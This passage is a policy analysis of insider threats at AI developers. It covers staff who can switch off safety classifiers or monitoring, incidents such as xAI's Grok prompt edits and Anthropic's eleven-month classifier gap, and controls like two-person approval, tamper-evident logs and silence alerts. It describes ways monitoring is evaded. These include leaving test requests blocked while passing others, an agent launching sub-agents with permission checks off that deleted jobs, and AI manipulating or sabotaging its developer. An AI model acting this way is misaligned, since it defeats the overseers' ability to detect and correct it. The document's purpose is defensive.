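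National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in early June 2026, may offer a way around this. According to *Just Security*, it directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and lists help with vetting staff as one option. The government could then keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation.

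That arrangement would address the main weakness of private vetting, but an engineer could lose a job because they were confused with someone else in a secret file. ODNI says that people who hold government clearances or sensitive positions can appeal if they lose their eligibility. AI company staff should have the same right, with an independent reviewer who can see the file even if the employee can't.

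Some people will still face limits because of their nationality. *Just Security* notes that the government's policy is to deny licences to share military technical data with Chinese nationals, and that a developer can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain such data. It suggests keeping those employees out of tests designed to produce weapons-related answers but letting them use the models for other work. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, so a developer that adopts their draft will have to write that part itself.

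## Staff who can change or switch off monitoring and safeguards

An engineer who runs a safety classifier can do serious harm by changing one setting, whereas someone who wants to sell a model's weights has to get terabytes of data past the company's defences. Limits on outbound data and decoy files don't prevent the setting change. It may also look like ordinary work, because these engineers routinely adjust thresholds and add exceptions. If they also administer the logs, they can erase the evidence.

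Staff without administrator access can also undermine monitoring. An analyst who closes valid alerts can make a working monitor useless without changing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the company kept using those tasks for longer than it should have.

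Managers, like attackers, may want a safeguard weakened, and may ask these staff for an exception because of a launch date or an important customer. An AI system could also try to influence these staff. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats it as a form of sabotage when an organisation's AI manipulates its decisions.

### Two edits to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok follows a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change how Grok behaves for all its users, without any retraining.

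In February 2025, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it after users complained. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help, according to Fortune (2025). He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. That is a weak explanation, because requiring a second person's approval could have stopped the edit whatever the employee believed.

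At about 3.15 am Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change broke its policies and that someone had circumvented its code review for prompts. The Decoder reports that xAI promised to publish the prompts, tighten the review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

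xAI also didn't explain how the person got around the review. A colleague may have approved the edit without reading it, or the person may have been able to write directly to the live system. A more careful reviewer would help in the first case. In the second, the review was only a custom, and xAI would need servers that reject any prompt without a second person's signature.

Users caught both edits because the results were public and strange. They probably wouldn't have noticed an edit that made Grok slightly more willing to answer dangerous questions. Publishing prompts helps outsiders spot such changes, but a developer can't safely publish its classifier thresholds or its list of exempt accounts.

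Publishing a change also doesn't show that it is a good one. In July 2025, xAI itself told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and users accused Grok of a tilt to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Review procedures protect a company from its employees but do little when its leaders want the change.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and accuses him of sabotaging model training in a research project. It confirmed the dismissal that October and later sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. It said that its commercial models were unaffected and that reports of 8,000 affected chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. The intern has reportedly denied responsibility.

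An anonymous open letter alleged that he attended the meetings where colleagues looked for the cause of the failures, and used what he learned to adjust the sabotage. Nobody has proved this. If it is true, he had inside knowledge of the investigation into his own actions, as did Williams, the Trenchant manager who investigated his own leak.

Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so engineers look for a bug before they suspect a colleague. They could check for both by comparing the code that ran with the code that reviewers approved, using a copy that nobody on the project can edit.

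### Eleven months without a classifier

A mistake let the roughly 50,000 contractors use Anthropic's models without biological-weapons filters. According to The Next Web, a setting intended only for internal use switched off the filters on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models. It also switched off the record of flagged messages, so none reached a reviewer. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026, and covered about 133 million exchanges.

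Anthropic's February risk report, published while the gap was open, listed real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them among its protections. It rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August, Anthropic raised that rating to low and acknowledged that the February report had not considered the contractors' platforms. The largest group of exempt users had therefore never gone through the vetting the report described.

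After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have served either harmless or harmful ends.

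This is reassuring about the 62 but less reassuring about the red-teaming conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. That job would also have been the best cover, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming conversations. If five of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all about 66% of the time. Anthropic's stronger argument is that most of the conversations were short, while serious help with a weapon would probably take weeks of repeated contact.

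The review was possible only because Anthropic still had the transcripts. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. If that limit had applied to the contractors' chats, the review would have covered only one of the eleven months. Developers therefore need to discover a missing safeguard well before they delete the records that would show who took advantage of it.

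Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about, and it has disclosed several others:

- thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its admission that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had failed for several model generations "without anyone noticing".
- An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log started an agent on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent launched others with their permission checks off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm it, as ai.rud.is notes.
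- A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that a model's unauthorised actions during a test in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

This evidence shows that a capable company can lose a safeguard for months without an attacker's help. An insider who deliberately switched one off and tried to hide it could expect it to stay off for at least as long. The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic is more careless than its competitors, which have published nothing comparable about their own safeguards.

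### Separating operators from auditors

Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person controls all of its steps. For a safety classifier, the division could look like this:

| Task | Who does it | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Write and tune the classifier | Safeguards engineers | Put a change into use |
| Put approved changes into use | Release engineers | Alter what the reviewers approved |
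| Store the logs | Security staff, on a separate system | Change the classifier |
| Test the classifier and audit exemptions | Auditors who report to a different executive | Change the classifier or the logs |

A small developer may have only four or five people who understand a given safeguard. The team that runs the classifiers and the team that monitors internal AI use could audit each other. They might go easy on each other, so an outsider should repeat some of the tests.

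Auditors also need enough access to find something wrong. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a written description can criticise its reasoning, but they can't discover that a classifier is switched off. In another exercise, which was closer to an audit, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities.

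### Approval for any weakening

As with access to the weights, one person should be able to tighten a safeguard immediately, but loosening it should require two people. This rule is difficult to apply because many changes tighten a safeguard in some ways and loosen it in others.

Suppose a classifier blocks 9,700 of 10,000 harmful test requests, and an engineer proposes a version that blocks 9,750. The new version may block 90 requests that the old one missed but let through 40 that the old one caught, and a malicious engineer would care only about those 40. The developer should therefore compare the two versions request by request. If the new one lets through anything harmful that the old one blocked, a second person has to review those requests before approving the new version.

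The same rule should cover changes that don't alter the classifier, such as muting an alert, checking a smaller sample of conversations or deleting logs sooner. It should also cover adding people to an existing exemption. Anthropic's internal setting may have been harmless while it applied to a few employees. With a limit of, say, 20 accounts per exemption, somebody would have had to ask why the setting needed to cover thousands of contractors.

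An insider could also weaken oversight by making a monitor so sensitive that analysts receive thousands of false alarms and stop reading them. An emergency change made by one person should therefore expire after a day unless a second person confirms it. Someone other than the original analyst should also recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts.

### Logs that operators can't edit

Each log entry should go immediately to a storage system that accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions. A different team should run that system, because otherwise the operators could change its rules.

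Tampering with a log can be detected if each entry includes a short code calculated from the whole entry before it. If somebody alters entry 100, its code no longer matches the one stored in entry 101. A person who controls the whole system could recalculate every later code, so the system should send the latest code to the auditors every hour. The recalculated codes would then not match the auditors' copies.

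This method detects changes to existing records, but not events that the system never recorded. In Anthropic's case, the setting stopped the flags from reaching the log, so there were no records of them to alter.

Comparing the number of requests the model's servers answer with an independent count of the requests the classifier checks would reveal that kind of gap. The 133 million exchanges over eleven months averaged about 400,000 a day, so a daily comparison would have shown hundreds of thousands of answers on the contractors' platforms and no recorded checks. The classifier has to record the requests it passes as well as those it flags, because otherwise an empty log could mean either that nobody misused the model or that the classifier was off.

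### Testing that a safeguard responds

Developers can also send test requests that a safeguard ought to catch. Every few minutes, a program can send a harmless marker phrase that the classifier must always block, to check that the classifier is connected. This doesn't show whether the classifier still recognises dangerous questions. To test that, auditors need realistic examples, which they should keep secret and change regularly. An insider who knows which requests are tests can leave those blocked and let everything else through, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions only when the software recognised an official test.

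The tests must cover every route by which people reach the model. If Anthropic had sent test requests only through its public service, every test would have passed throughout the eleven months. If a developer has 20 routes and one lacks its classifier, even a program that tests one route at random each hour will find the gap in 20 hours on average, but only if the faulty route is on its list of routes to test. That list should therefore come from network and billing records, which show where the model is in use, rather than from the safeguards team's memory.

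Some organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic now asks them to verify that each test environment is isolated before every evaluation. It added this check after finding that it had relied mainly on a single layer of defence, the environment's own settings. A similar check makes sense after every change to a safeguard, since a software update can disconnect a working classifier.

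### Alerts for silence

Most monitoring raises an alarm when something happens, but a disabled safeguard raises none. The developer therefore also needs an alert for when alarms stop.

Anthropic's later review gives a rough idea of how quickly a lack of flags could reveal a gap. The 440 flagged conversations outside its own teams come to about 1.3 a day. If flags arrived independently at a steady rate, the probability of a day without any would be 27%, and of a whole week without any, about one in 10,000. Real flags come in bursts because red-teamers work in campaigns, and the live classifiers may flag more or fewer conversations than Claude Sonnet 5 did. But even a cautious threshold of a month without flags would have revealed the gap ten months sooner.

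An alert that compares this week's flags with those from previous weeks would not have gone off, because the contractors' platforms had never produced any. The developer has to set a minimum level of flags in advance, based on traffic from similar users, and investigate any new route that falls below it. On routes with very little traffic, an absence of flags means almost nothing, and only test requests will help.

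The silence alert should go to the auditors as well as the operators. Otherwise the person who switched off the safeguard may be the one who receives the alert and explains it away.

### One exemption from request to expiry

Suppose a team wants to test how a new model answers questions about dangerous pathogens, but a classifier blocks the questions before they reach the model. An engineer asks for the team's test account to be exempted from the classifier.

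The request form has fields for one account, one classifier, one model, a reason and an end time, which the engineer sets to 5 pm on Thursday. It has no option to switch off logging. Blocking and logging are separate controls, so the team can see the model's answers while the company keeps a full record of the questions.

The system then lists the four people who can use the account, including a contractor who left the project in the spring. The engineer removes the contractor and resubmits the request.

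A safeguards engineer from another team checks whether the work needs the live model or could be done on an isolated copy. An auditor checks the list of users and the end time. Neither reports to the requesting engineer's manager, and each signs the exact change that the system will make. If either refuses, the requesting engineer can't ask someone else to approve it.

When the exemption takes effect on Monday afternoon, the system sends two test requests, one through the exempt account and one through an ordinary account. The first should reach the model and appear in the log, and the classifier should block the second. If the second request gets through, the exemption is wider than the approvers agreed to, and the system cancels the exemption.

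Over the next three days, a reviewer from outside both teams reads a sample of the conversations. On Wednesday at 3 am, the account sends several hundred questions from a device it has never used before. The analyst on duty suspends the exemption without waiting for a second person to agree. In the morning the engineer explains that the questions came from an automated run, and the reviewer checks this against the team's job schedule, which the engineer can't edit. Two people then have to agree to restore the exemption, which keeps its original end time.

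The exemption ends automatically at 5 pm on Thursday. The system then sends one more test request through the account to confirm that the classifier is blocking such requests again. If the test request isn't blocked, the system locks the account and alerts the auditors. If the team needs another day, the engineer has to submit a new exemption request, which the approvers will see beside the first one.

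## What AI developers promise and what the law requires

Developers mostly decide for themselves which of these controls to adopt. The largest companies publish policies that describe some of the controls, and laws in California and the EU now require companies to document some of them. Both the policies and the laws are vague about staff, and most let the company judge its own performance.

### What five companies have published

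Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, covers insiders in the most detail. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers them much more briefly. Delaney and colleagues quote its statement that safeguards must be robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external".

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. RAND's levels cover insiders only from SL3 upward, so a Google model could cross the biological threshold without the framework recommending any protection designed for insiders.

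Meta's February 2025 framework and xAI's August 2025 framework have no separate category for insiders. xAI's framework aims to stop theft by a motivated attacker who does not work for a state. Its literal wording covers an engineer like Li, whom xAI accuses of copying its files.

| Company | Insiders covered | Controls named | Who checks | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff who cannot reach the weights; the rest only in a recommendation to the industry | Two-party approval, hardware keys, bandwidth limits, central logs that AI will search | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer"; outside reviewers in some cases | Describes itself as voluntary |
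| OpenAI | Malicious "internal" actors, with no further definition | Least privilege, strong login, monitoring | Internal advisory group, board committee, outside security auditors | Company policy, open to revision |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on the RAND level | Those of the RAND level | Internal councils | The levels are recommendations |
| Meta | No separate category | Only a core team may use high-risk models | Senior managers | Company policy, open to revision |
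| xAI | No separate category | General security standards | Risk owners inside the company | Company policy, open to revision |

The table doesn't cover everything companies have promised, because they revise these policies often and California has required a separate legal framework since January 2026.

### Anthropic's exclusion of May 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic was preparing a security standard called ASL-3 for more dangerous models. The only insiders the standard did not have to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025 to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, the company applied the standard to a model for the first time.

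A footnote in the policy classes insiders as "sophisticated" if they have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, and as "basic" otherwise. The distinction does not depend on skill, so a skilled hacker who neither has such access nor can request it is a basic insider. The footnote does not define "state-compromised". Elsewhere, the policy also excludes state programmes that target Anthropic by compromising an insider.

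Biological and chemical weapons were one of the two dangers that Anthropic's ASL-3 was meant to address. Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's restrictions) than through theft. It added that so few employees could steal the weights that they did not change the risk much.

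The comparison with jailbreaks is plausible, but the point about numbers is weak, because a single thief can publish the weights for everyone. Anthropic also can't recall a stolen copy the way it can fix a jailbreak once it finds one.

Anthropic's main worry about automated AI research was that AI systems would sabotage its work from within, which does not require stealing weights. That is a fair reason to leave theft out when assessing that danger, but it does not address a human employee who sabotages the same work.

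Anthropic's promise excludes attacks by its own engineers but still covers criminal hackers, including one who takes over an engineer's account by phoning the help desk. Many of the same controls apply to both, so the company could not ignore the accounts of its most trusted staff.

### What version 3 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, dropped the fixed lists of controls for future models because they were "overly rigid". Under the new policy, developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low. The policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two parts treat insiders very differently.

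The industry recommendation goes far beyond anything in version 2.2. Under it, even malicious insiders with the highest access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers would probably need controls that restrict everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". They would also have to account for unauthorised changes to models and for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products.

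Anthropic's plan is more modest than the industry recommendations. The company promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, and to collect and analyse records of its critical development work. It says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own, because a careful company that stopped while others continued could leave the world less safe.

Version 3.4 keeps this division. The insider recommendation applies once models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay its work until it can make the necessary argument, but only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

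According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no leading developer can currently stop such attackers. Anthropic has thus raised its stated ambition since 2025 without promising much more protection against its own privileged staff.

### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

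Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their data centres. In November 2025, a critic argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The critic argued that if a senior executive at a cloud company ordered a theft and suspended the usual supervision, a competent team with unlimited physical access to the machines could extract the weights. The critic thought this unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. But the policy promised protection against such teams regardless of how likely they were to try.

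The argument fails if cloud staff count as sophisticated insiders, because the policy excluded such insiders. An Anthropic employee replied that the May 2025 change did exclude this threat, and cited a US government definition of insiders that seemed to support a broad reading. The critic answered that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff and perhaps its contractors. The critic estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100.

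The employee then clarified that "sophisticated insiders" was meant to cover people with authorised access to the weights, and was unsure why the policy referred to "systems that process" the weights. On this reading, cloud staff who can access the machines but are not authorised to access the weights are in scope after all. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such staff, but did not know every detail of how the company had checked its partners. Anthropic's deputy head of information security separately said that the ASL-3 protections applied to all its cloud environments, without exceptions.

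The wording of version 2.2 favours the critic. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and another clause requires Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment will meet the same standard. But whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on whether the cloud companies' hardware would keep out their own staff, which can't be settled by reading the policy. One defender pointed out that Amazon designs its servers to give its operators no access to customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access have often defeated such protections.

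Version 3 removed the disputed definitions from the main text without replacing them, although Anthropic still uses the term "sophisticated insiders" in its risk reports. A one-sentence definition of the term, stating whether it includes partners' staff, would resolve the ambiguity without helping an attacker. The definition matters more each year because Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing providers with uneven security.

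### What the law requires

| Rule | In force | What it requires on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The underlying duties since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Signatories must "protect against insider threats" |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" of unreleased weights |
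| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Substantially the same text as California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit of large developers |

The EU code is the most specific. It treats AI models as possible insiders, referring to theft or "sabotage carried out by models". It also calls for background checks on staff and contractors who could get access to the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter that contains these rules, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show the EU in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

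Anthropic divided insiders by their level of access, which the code does not do. But each signatory sets its own security goal, so excluding the most privileged staff from one standard is not clearly a violation. Regulators could reasonably ask Anthropic which of its other measures cover those staff.

California's and New York's laws give developers more discretion. Delaney and colleagues point out that both laws require companies to describe their safeguards and follow the description, but set no minimum standard. Large developers must explain how they manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" and report on that risk every three months or on "another reasonable schedule".

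In California, a company that breaks its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty gives a voluntary promise legal force once it is in the framework, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep promises general. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically breach California law.

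The Illinois audit could help with this. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first such audit requirement in any American state. How much it helps against insider risk will depend on how specific the developer's framework is. If the framework says only that the company limits access to weights, an auditor can confirm little more than that some limit exists.

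### Whether a developer must report unauthorised access

California's SB 53 treats unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer opened weights without permission and the company stopped them before they copied anything, the company would probably not have to report it. Even if someone stole a complete copy of a developer's best model, the developer could have no duty under that provision to tell the state, unless the theft had already led to death or injury or the incident met another part of the definition.

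California gives developers 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The rest of New York's text closely matches California's, and if its definition of an incident does too, it has the same gap.

The EU code is broader and requires signatories to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Its examples include serious cybersecurity breaches and the theft of weights. An insider's failed attempt might qualify, but only if the company judged it serious. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. That rule is meant to protect shareholders, so a brief intrusion that cost the company nothing might not meet the test.

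Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes a better rule for theft. It would require a report within 15 days of any unauthorised removal or malicious modification of weights, even if nobody was hurt. But it does not cover unauthorised access alone, so it would still not require a report about the engineer who was stopped in time.

According to The Next Web, the contractors who used Mythos Preview took no weights, so neither California's definition nor Anthropic's proposal clearly covers what they did. Anthropic described the incident in its August risk report, about four months after learning of it, but a less open company could have kept it secret.

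Regulators could close the gap by requiring companies to give prompt confidential notice when an insider deliberately gets around a control on weights or safeguards. For lesser violations, they could require only a quarterly count. Early notice of failed attempts would be especially useful if the same recruiter were approaching several companies.

### Secrecy and accountability

Developers have good reason to keep some details private. A list of decoy files, alert thresholds or approvers would help an insider more than it would inform the public. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that companies put their insider reports in a confidential annex for regulators, separate from what they publish about the behaviour of their models. They note that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish penetration tests.

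Secrecy also hides weaknesses from people who might demand improvements. Anthropic's August report lists ten security controls for weights, including two-party approval and limits on outbound bandwidth. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. If the six were random, there would be an 87% chance that two-party approval, the bandwidth limits, or both have a caveat (1 − 4/10 × 3/9). Readers can't tell whether a caveat is trivial or means, for example, that the control covers only half the machines.

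Anthropic has also narrowed internal access to the full reports. In version 3.0, it promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promises them to at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted copies to other staff with regular clearance. This follows the principle of least privilege, but it leaves fewer employees who could notice a false or outdated claim.

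Outside review can make up for some of this. Anthropic promises its reviewers nearly complete reports and lets them publish their disagreements, including on whether the redactions are justified. But a full review is required only if a report is significantly redacted and covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. Anthropic's yearly compliance review checks whether the company followed its procedures and does not assess whether the security works.

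Anthropic proposes that companies across the industry describe their security publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. They would also run regular penetration tests that include insider threats, and tell the agency what kinds of problems they found and whether they had fixed them. Anthropic would be subject to these rules and would benefit if they bound its competitors, but telling the public less than the agency is sensible and close to what Delaney and colleagues recommend.

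Confidential reporting has its own risks, because an agency that holds every developer's list of weaknesses becomes a target for the same states that want the weights. The most sensitive material should therefore stay at the company, where inspectors can read it and test the controls without taking copies. The agency also needs staff who can recognise a poor answer. Delaney and colleagues warn that the regulator's ability to assess reports limits how useful they are.

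Auditors may be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators on the rigour of their work and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. Pooled industry funding would reduce an auditor's dependence on any one client.

A reasonable division would be:

| Who receives it | What they should see |
|---|---|
| The public | Which insiders the company claims to stop, whether partners' staff are included, when outsiders last tested the controls, and serious incidents once it has fixed the cause |
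| The regulator, in confidence | How many people hold each kind of access, attempted violations, test results and unfixed weaknesses |
| Auditors, on the company's premises | Access logs, approval records, decoys, alert rules and live tests of the controls |

The public part would fit on a page and be of almost no use to an attacker. Anthropic already publishes some of it, including an admission that it can't stop its most privileged insiders. The other four companies could start by disclosing whether they can stop theirs.
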